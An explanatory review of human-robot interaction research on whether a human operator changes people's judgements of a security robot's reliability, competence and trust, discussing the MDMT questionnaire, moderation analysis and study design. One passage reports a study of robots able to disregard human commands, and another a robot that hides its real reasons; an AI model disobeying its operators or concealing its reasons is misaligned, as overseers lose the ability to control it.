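# How human oversight of a robot affects judgements of its reliability, competence and trustworthiness

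## What is compared and how trust in a robot is measured

Human oversight of a robot means that a person, the operator, can watch the robot and stop, correct or approve what it does. Engineers usually add an operator to make a robot safer or better at its job, but the operator may also affect how reliable and competent other people think the robot is, and whether they would trust it. Researchers in human-robot interaction study these judgements by describing or showing a robot to participants, varying the operator's role, and comparing participants' ratings of the robot.

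Suppose a security robot patrolling a car park at night finds one person beating another. It drives between them and holds off the attacker until the victim gets away. In one version of the story it is a lone robot, which people believe acts without a human operator. In the other, an operator watches through the robot's cameras and works with it. The robot's movements and the victim's escape are the same in both versions. Comparing people's ratings can show whether they judge the robot itself to be more reliable and competent when it has an operator, and whether this depends on how right or wrong they think it is for a robot to step into a fight at all. Shiomi, Kochenborger Duarte and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of case for Japan and the United States in *Trust in teleoperated and autonomous robots engaging in the defense of others*.

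### What counts as oversight

"With an operator" can mean several things, and studies often treat them as one.

The operator may have to approve each act before the robot performs it. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a six-level scale, drawn up by Roy and colleagues, for how a robot communicates with a human teammate. At the lowest level, the robot asks the teammate to choose among several options. At the next, it names one option and asks for a yes or no. Further up, it announces its choice and allows a veto, then announces its choice without allowing one, and at the top it acts without proposing anything. The difference between approval and veto matters in a fight because a robot that needs a yes waits while the operator is looking at another screen, whereas a robot that is only open to a veto goes ahead.

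In other setups, the operator monitors a robot that acts by itself and takes over only when there is a reason to. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 search-and-rescue missions of this kind. The operators said they took over to speed up the mission, cover ground more efficiently, get robots through rough terrain, send them to the most promising areas first, and keep them better coordinated. Most of these reasons have little to do with a robot failing, so an onlooker who concludes from a takeover that the robot made a mistake will often be wrong.

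In teleoperation the operator directs the robot's actions from a distance, so the robot contributes a body and perhaps helps steady the controls. In some experiments, though, participants are simply told that a robot is teleoperated. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants watched a video of a robot after being told either that it had artificial intelligence and could behave fully autonomously or that a human controlled it from another room. The robot's behaviour was the same in both cases. Experimenters can also have a hidden operator control a robot that seems to act alone, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The ratings depend on what the participant believes, so the definition of a lone robot above is based on belief.

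Finally, a person may stand beside the robot and do nothing. Strictly, this is not oversight, since nobody has given that person any power over the robot. Participants may still assume the person has that power, because most people expect a uniformed employee next to a machine to know where the stop button is. If a study mentions only "a human operator", participants have to guess what the operator can do.

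A finding about one of these arrangements may not apply to another, because a teleoperated robot makes few of its own decisions, whereas a monitored robot makes all of them until a person takes over.

### Trust, perceived reliability, perceived competence and actual reliability

The most common questionnaire in this field, the *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, comes with a definition of trust as a relation in which one party accepts vulnerability because it expects the other's future actions to show some mix of performance (ability and reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence). The MDMT entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, quotes the definition in full.

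Perceived reliability is how consistent and dependable people judge the robot to be, and perceived competence is how capable and skilled they think it is. A cleaning robot that covers the same small patch of floor every morning is reliable but not especially competent, while a robot hand that solves a very hard puzzle on one try in three is more competent than reliable.

A robot's actual reliability is how often it does what it should. Participants who read a story about a car park cannot observe this, but those who work with a real robot partly can. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of oversight, because changing the operator's role usually changes performance too. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people steered a robot along a path with more or less help from its automation. They trusted the robot more when it had more autonomy, even though they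 had less control over it. However, they also followed the path much more accurately in that condition, and those who struggled to follow it trusted the robot less. The higher trust ratings may therefore reflect the robot's autonomy or simply its better performance.

Rating a robot also differs from deciding to rely on it. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust between humans and autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which a domestic robot's faulty operation affected people's reported trust but did not seem to affect whether they would cooperate with it on other tasks.

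### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

Most of the distinctions above are based on adjectives in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Participants rate how well each of 16 or 20 short terms fits a robot. The terms are grouped into subscales of four, which measure either performance trust (that the robot can do the job) or moral trust (that it is ethical and well-meaning). The HRI Scale Database lists the items in the first version, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists those in the second.

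| Half | First version (16 items) | Second version (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | **Capable:** capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | **Competent:** competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | **Ethical:** ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | **Ethical:** ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
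| Moral trust | **Sincere:** sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | **Transparent:** transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | (no such subscale) | **Benevolent:** benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The Capable subscale of the first version and the Competent subscale of the second contain the same four words, so results on perceived competence carry over fairly well between versions.

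Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, explain where the subscales came from. They expected two kinds of trust, one in what an agent can do and one in its good character. They asked people to place each of 62 words on a line between the two, but the answers fitted four groups better than two. In a follow-up, people sorted 32 terms, plus some unrelated filler, into bins labelled Reliable, Capable, Sincere, Ethical and Other. For the top items in each bin, 51% to 88% of people agreed on the placement. For the second version of the measure, 92 people sorted 41 terms into unlabelled bins and could use two to six of them. About 74% used four or more, and the names they gave their bins matched the four earlier groups plus benevolence.

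To score the questionnaire, a researcher averages the four items of each subscale. Each item originally runs from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"), but some teams use a 1-to-7 agreement scale, so averages from different studies are not always directly comparable. Participants can also tick "Does Not Fit" when a term makes no sense for the robot, and the researcher treats that item as missing. Malle and Ullman report that participants choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. The option is sensible, but it can complicate comparisons between a lone robot and one with an operator. If the operator's presence changes people's willingness to rate how "principled" a robot is, the two averages for moral trust come from different selections of people.

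The items within each subscale agree well with one another. Malle and Ullman report values from the .70s to the .90s for Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of such agreement, which has a maximum of 1. But the subscales also correlate with each other, often above .50, and a principal components analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions that account for the ratings, typically finds only two. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may have a finer set of concepts about trust than they use when judging any particular robot. However, they also cite the last study of Ullman's dissertation, in which ratings on all five subscales changed differently in response to different kinds of new information. Information about a robot's kindness, for example, changed the Benevolent ratings more than the others.

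The Multidimensional Measure of Trust still lacks validation against an independent standard, as its developers acknowledge, because human-robot interaction has few validated standards. The HRI Scale Database scored the first version at 62% on a 13-point checklist of good practice in scale development and found no reported test of validity. The database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust - version 2* gives the newer version 23%. That low score reflects gaps in reporting more than poor quality, because the reviewers scored the published paper, while the details of the scale's development are in Ullman's dissertation.

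*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a more serious objection, about how the MDMT was tested. Its developers had people read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rate the robot, read something new and rate it again. A measure that passes this test may still not work reliably when people interact with a robot, physically or in simulation. In research on oversight, the MDMT is therefore better supported for studies that use written scenarios than for those closest to real use.

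### Do reliability and competence move together?

The largest of these tests is directly relevant to whether perceived reliability and perceived competence are distinct. For *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) recruited 798 people online and analysed the answers of 759. Each participant read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane, and rated it on the 16 items. They rated it again after its behaviour changed, either up or down, on one of the four dimensions. The four settings, four dimensions and two directions of change gave 32 conditions of about 25 people each.

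For reliability, a robot that had completed its task 7 times out of 10 then completed it either 10 times out of 10 or 4 out of 10. For ethics, the airport robot that picks travellers for pat-downs had followed most of the airport's procedures, and then either followed all of them or disregarded them. For capability, the robot then acted either by itself or only after a supervisor prompted it. For sincerity, it either gave the reason for its choices or hid the real one.

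Whether the news was good or bad strongly affected ratings on all four subscales. It accounted for 43% of the variation in Reliable ratings, 39% in Capable ratings, and 17% in each of the two moral subscales, Ethical and Sincere. But evidence about one quality did not change only the ratings of that quality. Reliable and Capable ratings rose and fell together, and so did Ethical and Sincere ratings. A principal components analysis of the changes found two components, one containing all eight performance items and the other all eight moral items. Ullman and Malle concluded that the results best supported two dimensions, but added that even these two behaved rather similarly.

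This is decent evidence for separating performance trust from moral trust. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot tell reliability from competence, because the study barely tested this. The manipulation of capability had little effect (it accounted for at most 3% of the variation), so the study could not show what happens when a robot becomes clearly more capable but no more reliable. And a rise from 7 successes in 10 to 10 in 10 suggests that a robot is both more reliable and more competent. Other researchers use a success rate to represent competence. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, the "highly competent" robot guesses right in three out of four rounds of a shell game, and the less competent one in one out of four. Since a success rate can represent reliability in one study and competence in another, it is not surprising that ratings of the two rise together.

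*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) compares a straightforward handover with a deceptive one. The researchers built a robot arm that offers a cone-shaped object on the end of a rod, as Turkish ice cream vendors do. In the straightforward handover, the arm simply presented the cone. In the deceptive handover, it first performed five tricks, such as bouncing the cone sideways or swinging it away in a large arc as the person's hand came close, and then offered it again. Ninety-one people took part, and the team analysed data from 90 of them. Each person experienced both handovers and rated the robot on the second version of the MDMT after each one.

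Perceived reliability fell sharply after the tricks, with a partial eta squared of .50 (Kim and colleagues count .14 or more as large). Perceived competence rose, but this effect was much smaller, at .06 (medium by the same standard), and was not significant within any of the three groups that saw short, medium or long versions of the tricks. It is therefore safer to conclude only that perceived reliability can fall without perceived competence falling too. Kim and colleagues think that people saw the smooth, well-timed dodges as a sign of skill. Scores on all three moral subscales also fell.

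Scores on the two performance subscales often rise and fall together, but they diverge when a robot does something skilful but unpredictable. An operator could well have the opposite effect, making the robot seem more reliable but less competent. A study that averages the eight performance items into one score would then report no effect of the operator, because the two effects would cancel out. Such averaging is fairly common. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* combined the two subscales, and the combined score correlated at .87 with a single question about trust, which suggests that in that study the eight items added little information beyond that question.

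Moral trust and performance trust, the two halves of the questionnaire, can also change separately, though the evidence from live interaction is limited. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a hidden operator made a small humanoid robot behave in a way meant to violate people's trust. Moral trust dropped significantly, but performance trust did not. However, the analysis included only 14 people, after technical faults excluded another ten, and the result for performance trust (p = .07) was close to the usual threshold for significance.

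### The robot, or the robot and its operator

In the car park example, a participant hears that an operator worked with the robot and gives "reliable" a 6. It is unclear whether the 6 applies to the robot or to the whole arrangement of robot, cameras, radio link and human.

An older questionnaire, the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, explicitly covers the people working with the robot as well as the robot itself. It has items such as "The operator is dependable" and "The supervisor is dependable", and others on the team's communication, coordination, planning and backup. Of its 37 items, only about the last eight concern the machine and its controls, including the sensor data, the navigation and the end effectors (the grippers or tools at the end of a robot's arm). A poor robot with an excellent crew could therefore receive a high total score.

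The MDMT's items are only about the agent being rated. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because participants still decide what counts as part of the robot. The problem is worst with teleoperation, where a rating of "skilled" may reflect the operator's driving. With monitoring, participants might reasonably think that the robot and operator together will fail less often than the robot alone, since the operator catches some of its errors, and let that belief raise their rating of how dependable the robot is. Researchers who want to know about the robot itself have to ask for separate ratings of the robot, the operator and the two together, or at least tell participants which of these they are rating.

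### Three rival expectations

Earlier research gives reasons to expect an operator to raise ratings of the robot and reasons to expect the opposite.

The operator may raise ratings by serving as a backup. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* summarises a survey by Munjal Desai and colleagues in which people were most comfortable parking their own car and least comfortable having a fully autonomous car park it with no possibility of a manual override. By analogy, a robot that someone can stop should worry people less than one that nobody can. The analogy is loose, however, because the override in the survey let a human take back the car, and the survey measured comfort rather than how dependable people thought the car was. The respondents also may not have had any experience with such vehicles.

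An operator may instead lower ratings by signalling that the robot needs help. Sousa Silva and colleagues had 76 people play a resource game with a remote robot teammate that either announced what it would collect next, asked for confirmation, or asked the person to choose. On a seven-point scale of perceived autonomy, the robot that announced its choice scored 4.86, the one that asked for confirmation 4.43, and the one that asked the person to choose 4.10. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, since a robot that asks is leaving the decision to someone else. But people also rated the more deferential robot as less able to plan and to carry out its own actions, though no worse at sensing its surroundings. The robot did not need the answers to its questions, so the drop in perceived ability had no basis in its actual ability.

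In a 2019 study, Ullman and Malle tried to make a robot seem less capable by writing that it now acted only after a supervisor prompted it, but this hardly counted against the robot with participants. A written mention of a supervisor may be too subtle to change people's judgements, or people may see prompts as an ordinary part of airport security work.

The remaining possibility is that the operator takes the credit. This idea comes from research on attribution, which is how people assign causes and responsibility. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* reports an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed humans most when something went wrong, then robots, then the environment. People blamed a robot more when the researchers described it as autonomous than when they described it as non-autonomous, but still less than they blamed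 the human. The experiment studied blame, but if credit works the same way, an operator should receive part of the praise when the robot in the car park succeeds, and people should judge the robot more favourably when it works alone.

In a story where the robot succeeds, the needs-help account and the credit account both predict lower ratings for a robot with an operator, but their predictions differ when the robot fails. On the needs-help account, people take the operator as a sign that the robot is weak, so a supervised robot that lets the attacker through should still seem less competent than a lone robot that does the same. On the credit account, people assign responsibility to the human first, so the operator should take much of the blame and the lone robot's ratings should fall more.

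## Experiments with described robots: an operator present or absent

Researchers can turn the car park comparison into an experiment by randomly assigning each participant to read one version of the story. Any difference between the average ratings then comes either from the operator or from chance. To answer the whole question, they would also have to ask participants to rate the robot's reliability and competence separately, and to say how right or wrong it is for the robot to step in.

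No published experiment appears to do all of this. The closest in subject is a study by Shiomi and colleagues, published in *Advanced Robotics* in October 2025, which compares teleoperated and autonomous robots that defend other people. In the car park, however, the robot drives itself and the operator works alongside it. It is still unknown whether that kind of operator raises ratings of the robot's reliability and competence, and whether any such effect depends on morality. Other experiments test parts of this question, and they are easier to interpret once "depends on" is defined precisely.

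### How morality could change the effect of an operator

Moderation is the case in which the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on another factor. Researchers usually test for it by fitting an equation to everyone's ratings:

rating = b0 + b1·O + b2·M + b3·O·M

O is 1 if the participant read about a robot with an operator and 0 if the participant read about a lone robot. M is the perceived morality of the intervention, here on a scale from −3 (completely wrong) to +3 (completely right). The four b's are numbers that the researcher estimates from the data. Setting O to 1 and then to 0 gives the predicted ratings of the two robots:

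- with an operator: b0 + b1 + b2·M + b3·M
- lone robot: b0 + b2·M

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the oversight gap, b1 + b3·M, which is how much higher people rate the robot when it has an operator. If b3 is zero, the gap is the same for everyone. If b3 is negative, the gap shrinks as people approve more of what the robot did.

Suppose b0 = 4.5, b1 = 0.4, b2 = 0.5 and b3 = −0.2, all invented values. Someone who finds the intervention mildly wrong (M = −1) then rates the robot 0.6 higher when it has an operator, compared with only 0.2 higher for someone who finds the intervention mildly right (M = +1).

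| Perceived morality (M) | Lone robot | Robot with operator | Oversight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| +1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| +2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| +3 | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |

(All values are invented.)

Both robots get better ratings from people who approve more. The coefficient b2 measures this effect, which would be there without any moderation. Moderation concerns only the gap in the last column. In this example the gap closes at M = +2 and then reverses, so the lone robot gets better ratings from the people who approve most strongly. Researchers should be careful with the last row, because the equation assumes a straight line. If nearly all the participants answered between −1 and +1, it will still produce a figure for +3, but almost nobody's answers will support it.

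The coefficient b1 is also easy to misread as "the effect of the operator", because it measures the gap only at M = 0. If the researcher had scored the same answers from 1 to 7 instead of from −3 to +3, b1 would be 1.2, because M = 0 would then lie below the bottom of the scale.

Reliability and competence each need their own equation, and the rival expectations about operators lead to different guesses for each. If people see the operator as a backup, b1 should be positive for reliability. b3 would plausibly be negative, because a person who can stop the robot matters more to someone who dislikes what the robot is about to do. If people see the operator as a sign that the robot needs help, b1 should be negative for competence, with no obvious implication for b3.

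Detecting moderation takes many more participants than detecting an average effect. For example, an experiment might divide participants equally among four groups, which differ in whether they read about an operator and whether the act described is one that people find mildly right or mildly wrong. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the experiment needs about 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average oversight gap of 0.4 points. It needs about 1,300, four times as many, for the same chance of detecting that the gap is 0.6 for one act and 0.2 for the other. This is because moderation is a difference between two gaps, and each gap is estimated from only half of the participants. A small experiment that finds no moderation may well have missed it.

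### The security-robot experiment

*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) comes closest to testing such a pattern. Its 340 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, answered questions about an autonomous security robot. One existing robot of this general type, the Knightscope K5, is about one and a half metres tall and weighs about 180 kilograms. It monitors a set area by itself and passes its data to human analysts, who make the decisions.

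Lyons and colleagues varied the robot's decision authority, which is how far it was free to act on its intentions, and whether the description presented those intentions as benevolent or self-protective. They then measured how much participants trusted the robot, how trustworthy they found it and whether they wanted it in use.

Participants trusted the benevolent robot more than the self-protective one. There were also several interactions between intent and decision authority, so the effect of one depended on the other. Lyons and colleagues took these to mean that intent may matter most when the robot can decide whether to act on it. This is plausible, because a robot's intent has little effect on what it does if a human makes every decision.

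Lyons and colleagues describe the pattern in terms of intent, but it also has a consequence for oversight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot with wide authority gets a trust rating of 5.5 if it is benevolent and 4.3 if it is self-protective, while a robot with narrow authority gets 5.3 and 4.9. Benevolence then adds 1.2 points when the robot has discretion and only 0.4 when it doesn't, which is the pattern they suggest. In the same example, narrowing the robot's authority raises trust in the self-protective robot by 0.6 and lowers trust in the benevolent one by 0.2. Whatever the numbers, if intent matters more under wide authority, then narrowing authority must help the self-protective robot's rating more than the benevolent one's. In the equation above, b3 is negative if M stands for benevolence and O for narrow authority.

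The interaction does not show whether limiting the robot helps overall. Adding 0.6 to both narrow-authority ratings in the example leaves the interaction unchanged, but limiting the robot then raises trust in both cases, by 1.2 and 0.4. An interaction shows where an operator is likely to help more, but the operator could still help everywhere, nowhere or only in some cases.

This is hard to apply directly to the car park. Decision authority isn't quite the same as the presence of an operator, since a robot with little authority may be following either a human's decisions or fixed rules. People might find a robot that follows rules very predictable without thinking that anyone is watching it. A robot's intent also differs from the morality of its act. A participant can believe that a robot means well and still think that a machine should not step between two people in a fight. The ratings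 also concerned trust and trustworthiness in general, so they do not show whether people thought the supervised robot was more dependable, more skilled or safer to have around.

By the calculation above, 340 participants is also a small sample for detecting an interaction unless it is large, and small experiments that do find an interaction tend to overestimate it. The result hardly justifies wording stronger than "may matter the most".

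Participants were also more willing to see the robot used in a military setting than in a public one. This may be because people assume a soldier or commander is in charge of any military robot, so the setting itself suggests oversight. But they may equally have been thinking about who is likely to get hurt, or about a robot following them around a shopping centre.

An earlier experiment, *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), crossed stated intent with the robot's reliability and measured their effects on trust, trustworthiness and people's willingness to endorse using the robot. The later experiment crossed intent with authority. Neither crossed authority with reliability, which would be more useful for the question about operators. To tell the needs-help account from the credit account, an experiment has to include a robot that fails, both with and without an operator.

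### The problem with measuring morality after the story

Lyons and colleagues assigned the robot's intent, so participants' own opinions could not affect which robot they read about. Perceived morality is harder to handle because each participant judges it for themselves. The convenient method is to ask people, after they read the story, how reliable the robot is and how right it was to step in, then use the second answer as M in the equation.

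But by then participants already know whether there was an operator, which may have affected their answer. Many people would presumably find it more acceptable for a robot to enter a fight if a human was involved in the decision. M is then partly a result of oversight, and an analysis that treats it as a separate condition can show moderation where there is none.

In an invented example, a hundred people read each version of the story. Half are at ease with robots and rate this one's reliability at 6, and the other half are wary and rate it at 4. The operator doesn't affect anyone's reliability rating but does affect some moral judgements. When the robot is alone, everyone at ease says the intervention was right and everyone wary says it was wrong. With an operator, 25 of the 50 wary people feel reassured and say it was right.

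| | Lone robot | Robot with operator |
|---|---|---|
| Call the intervention right | 50 people, average 6.0 | 75 people, average 5.3 |
| Call the intervention wrong | 50 people, average 4.0 | 25 people, average 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100 people, average 5.0 | 100 people, average 5.0 |

(All values are invented.)

The bottom row correctly shows that the operator made no difference to perceived reliability. But a researcher who splits the participants by their moral judgement will report that the operator lowers perceived reliability among people who approve of the intervention and has no effect on the others. This result would be plausible but false. The averages in the top row differ only because 25 wary people have moved into it. Random assignment made the two groups of a hundred alike, but sorting them by an answer they gave after reading the story undid this.

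Holding M constant can also make the operator's effect look too small, if the operator raises perceived reliability partly by making the intervention seem more right. For example, if the operator raises M by half a point, and each point of M adds half a point to the reliability rating, then a quarter of a point of the operator's effect comes through morality. Holding M constant removes that quarter point from the estimate.

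The reliability rating can also influence the moral one. A participant who has just rated the robot as dependable may be more inclined to say that it was right to step in, since a dependable robot is less likely to hurt the wrong person. Changing the order of the questions for half of the participants would reveal some of this effect, but it can't remove the operator's influence, because the story mentions the operator before any questions are asked.

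A better method is to ask participants, before they read about the car park, how morally acceptable it would be for a robot to use its body to protect a person from an attacker. The operator cannot have influenced that answer. This method has two problems: the question reveals what the experiment is about, and people's general opinion about robots and fights may differ from their opinion of the particular fight in the story. Asking a few days earlier, among other questions, would help with the first problem.

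Even so, people who approve in advance will differ from people who don't in other ways. They may like technology more or worry more about crime. If the oversight gap is smaller among them, the researcher has learned who responds to an operator, but not whether their moral approval is the reason.

To show that, the researcher has to vary the act, so that some participants read about an intervention that most people find right and others about one that most people find wrong. It is difficult to change the morality of the act and nothing else. People are more likely to think it wrong for a robot to knock the attacker down than to block the way, but a robot that knocks someone down also looks stronger and faster, which will affect ratings of its competence. It would be better to keep the robot's movements the same and change the facts around the act. These facts should not make the robot seem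 mistaken. If the "attacker" in one story is a security guard restraining a thief, the robot has misread the scene, which is a failure of competence. Changing what happened beforehand might work, for instance by making the person under attack the one who started the fight. A separate group of people should rate the morality and difficulty of each version before the main experiment begins.

### Other descriptions of robots with and without human control

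In an experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, 176 people in the United States watched videos either of robots that could disregard human commands or of robots that could only obey them. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a survey of research on robot security, reports that people saw the robots that could disobey as more of a realistic threat, meaning a danger to jobs, resources and safety. Participants also reported their general attitudes to robots and their support for research on them. According to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), people felt more negative (more "uneasy" or "nervous", for example) about social and emotional dealings with the robots that could disobey. Złotowski and colleagues attributed this to a combination of realistic threats and threats to people's sense that humans are unique. Their explanation relies on threat ratings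 given after the videos, so it has the same problem as explanations that rely on morality measured after a story.

This result may not show that people find an operator a reassuring backup, because the two kinds of robot differ in obedience, which is not the same as having an operator. A robot with nobody watching it in a car park may still stop as soon as anyone tells it to, and a robot with an operator could in principle ignore the operator's commands. People may have disliked a robot that refuses orders much more than they would dislike one that works by itself.

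People can feel threatened by a robot and still think it competent, since a robot that could take their jobs must be fairly good at those jobs. Quite possibly, human control makes a robot seem both less threatening and less capable. Researchers who asked only about unease would then conclude that people prefer a controlled robot, but they could conclude the opposite if they asked only about skill.

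Describing a robot as autonomous can also work in its favour. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* studies moral consideration, meaning how far people think an AI's own interests count, and defines autonomy as the capacity to behave independently, without human control or supervision. It cites a finding by Lima and colleagues that people are more willing to grant rights to AIs and robots described as "fully autonomous". The suggested explanation is that autonomy makes a machine seem more like a person. Moral consideration is separate from moral trust, since people can think it wrong to mistreat a robot without thinking that the robot will behave well. But the finding does show how much a single word can change a description. Participants may take "autonomous" to mean that the robot has no operator, can refuse orders, has something like a mind and is technically advanced,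 and any of these could affect their ratings.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without an operator. The experiment examined three possible reasons why people oppose these weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. People's attitudes depended significantly on how much more error-prone or less error-prone they believed the weapons to be than human-operated systems.

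The weapons experiment shows that beliefs about reliability change what people think of doing without an operator, whereas the car park question is whether an operator changes beliefs about reliability. Still, the result suggests that when a story gives no error rates, participants are likely to supply their own, and many will probably assume that a robot with an operator makes fewer harmful mistakes. An experimenter could test this by stating the same record in both versions of the story, for example that the robot has handled 19 of its last 20 incidents correctly. The oversight gap should disappear if participants were using the operator as a clue to the missing record, and remain if something else about the operator matters to them.

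A human role can also lower expectations. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* describes an experiment in which people played a computer game with an AI or with what they took to be another person. The "person" was also an AI, but the experimenters gave it some odd habits and used on-screen messages to suggest that the game was waiting for another human player to join. People trusted the openly artificial player more, perhaps because they expect a machine to be more consistent than a human. Since consistency is one of the four items on the MDMT's Reliable subscale, telling participants that a human helps to steer a robot could make it seem less reliable. But the supposed human really did behave less consistently, so the experiment can't show that believing the player was human caused the difference in trust. A written story avoids this problem because the experimenter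 can change what participants believe about the operator without changing the robot's behaviour.

Participants may have overlooked the supervisor in Ullman and Malle's airport story. An experimenter who uses a written story should ask participants at the end what the operator could do and whether the operator did it. If many of them don't remember an operator, the experiment hasn't tested oversight.

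### From a description to a robot in the room

Written stories and videos keep the robot's performance identical and let researchers study a violent attack without putting anyone in danger. They are also cheap enough for researchers to recruit the thousand or more people a test of moderation may need.

The control is less complete than it looks, though, because participants fill in whatever the description leaves out. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), for example, 326 people aged 18 to 78 watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle into a bin. The study examined how perceived reliability changes with the kind of failure, which could be a slip (roughly, doing the right thing badly), a mistake (doing the wrong thing) or a lapse (forgetting to do something). Its hypotheses concerned people who watch an autonomous robot, but a person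 teleoperated the arm in every video so that it would fail in the required way, and participants were not told this.

This method is sensible for a study of failures, since all the participants were equally uninformed, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of oversight. Most viewers presumably thought that the arm was acting by itself, but some may have suspected a hidden operator. Participants who read the lone-robot version of a story therefore have to be told outright that nobody is monitoring the robot or able to stop it. That statement could worry people who would otherwise never have thought about oversight, so part of the measured gap may come from the statement and not from the operator. Comparing both versions with a third that doesn't mention oversight would show which of them changes the ratings.

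Readers of a story are also told that an operator is watching. Someone being beaten in a car park sees a machine drive up and can't tell whether there is a person behind its cameras, unless the robot has a screen or a voice that makes this clear. An operator could therefore raise ratings considerably in a written experiment and have no effect on the people the robot protects. The written result is more relevant to people who also learn about the robot by reading, such as residents deciding whether they want one on their street.

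Trust, as the MDMT defines it, involves accepting vulnerability, and participants answering questions at home risk nothing. Asking them to imagine themselves as the victim or a passer-by might help, but they would still only be predicting how they would feel. They also judge the incident already knowing how it ended. In a real attack, people have to decide whether to rely on the robot before they know if it will work, which is probably when the possibility of someone stepping in matters most to them.

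The little evidence from people who met a robot in person is mixed. In a test with 33 people, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, found slightly higher reliability and capability ratings when people believed the robot was autonomous, but neither difference was significant. Participants in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) rated a robot as more intelligent when an operator controlled it, but the operator also adapted to each participant in a way that the autonomous version did not. In an experiment covered by Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, people were more likely to trust a robot that assisted a human authority than one that was the authority. An effect found with written stories may therefore not have the same direction when people meet a robot.

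The influence of a description should also weaken as people see more of the robot. In a simple model with invented numbers, one person has read about a robot with an operator and expects it to succeed 9 times in 10, while another has read about a robot working alone and expects 7 in 10. Each gives this expectation as much weight as ten observed attempts. Both then watch the robot succeed in 24 of 30 attempts. The first person's estimate becomes (9 + 24) out of 40, or about 83%, and the second's becomes (7 + 24) out of 40, or about 78%, so the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. Real people don't average so neatly, and a single dramatic failure may count for more than many quiet successes. But if the model is roughly right, studies that use descriptions are most informative about first encounters. These could be the encounters that matter for a security robot, because few people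 will ever see the same one break up many fights.

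## How moral approval of a robot's act affects trust in it

People who think a robot was right to step into a fight will probably trust its morals more. It is less obvious why they would also think it more skilled or dependable. If they do, an operator could also raise ratings of the robot's reliability and competence just by making the intervention seem more acceptable. The coefficient b2 in the moderation formula measures this link between approval and ratings.

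### Why approval might spread to skill and dependability

One possible reason is a halo effect, in which a general good or bad impression affects every specific rating. A participant who dislikes what the robot did may mark it down on everything. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz asked people how much they would trust an agent as a co-worker, how comfortable they would feel relying on it in a dangerous task, how intelligent it was and how well its co-workers liked it. The answers correlated at .53 to .83, which is high for questions about such different things. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible belief that intelligent agents are safer to rely on.

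Participants may also treat the act as evidence of the robot's ability. To intervene well in a fight, a robot has to tell the attacker from the victim and predict what each will do next. Someone who thinks the robot was wrong to step in may conclude that it misread the scene. They may also think that a robot that broke one rule could break others, and so rate it as less "predictable", which is one of the four items on the MDMT's Reliable subscale.

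If moral approval spreads to performance trust through a halo effect, the act should change moral trust more than performance trust, because the moral items are closest to what participants have just judged. If participants instead use the act as evidence of ability, performance trust could change just as much or more, and this effect should shrink when the story makes clear that the robot understood the scene perfectly.

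Trust in a robot can also affect moral approval of its acts. People may approve of a robot's act because they already think the robot is competent, just as they let an experienced surgeon do things with a knife that they would not accept from anyone else.

### Advice to act and advice to hold back

To test the spread, researchers have to vary the act and measure both kinds of trust. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, did this with a story set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman can switch it to a side rail, which would save the four but kill a miner working there. He asks his assistant for an opinion. The researchers varied whether the assistant was a human or an "advanced state-of-the-art robot", and whether it recommended switching the train or leaving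 it alone. Participants then rated the assistant on the first version of the MDMT. The researchers averaged the Reliable and Capable items into a score for "capacity trust", another name for performance trust.

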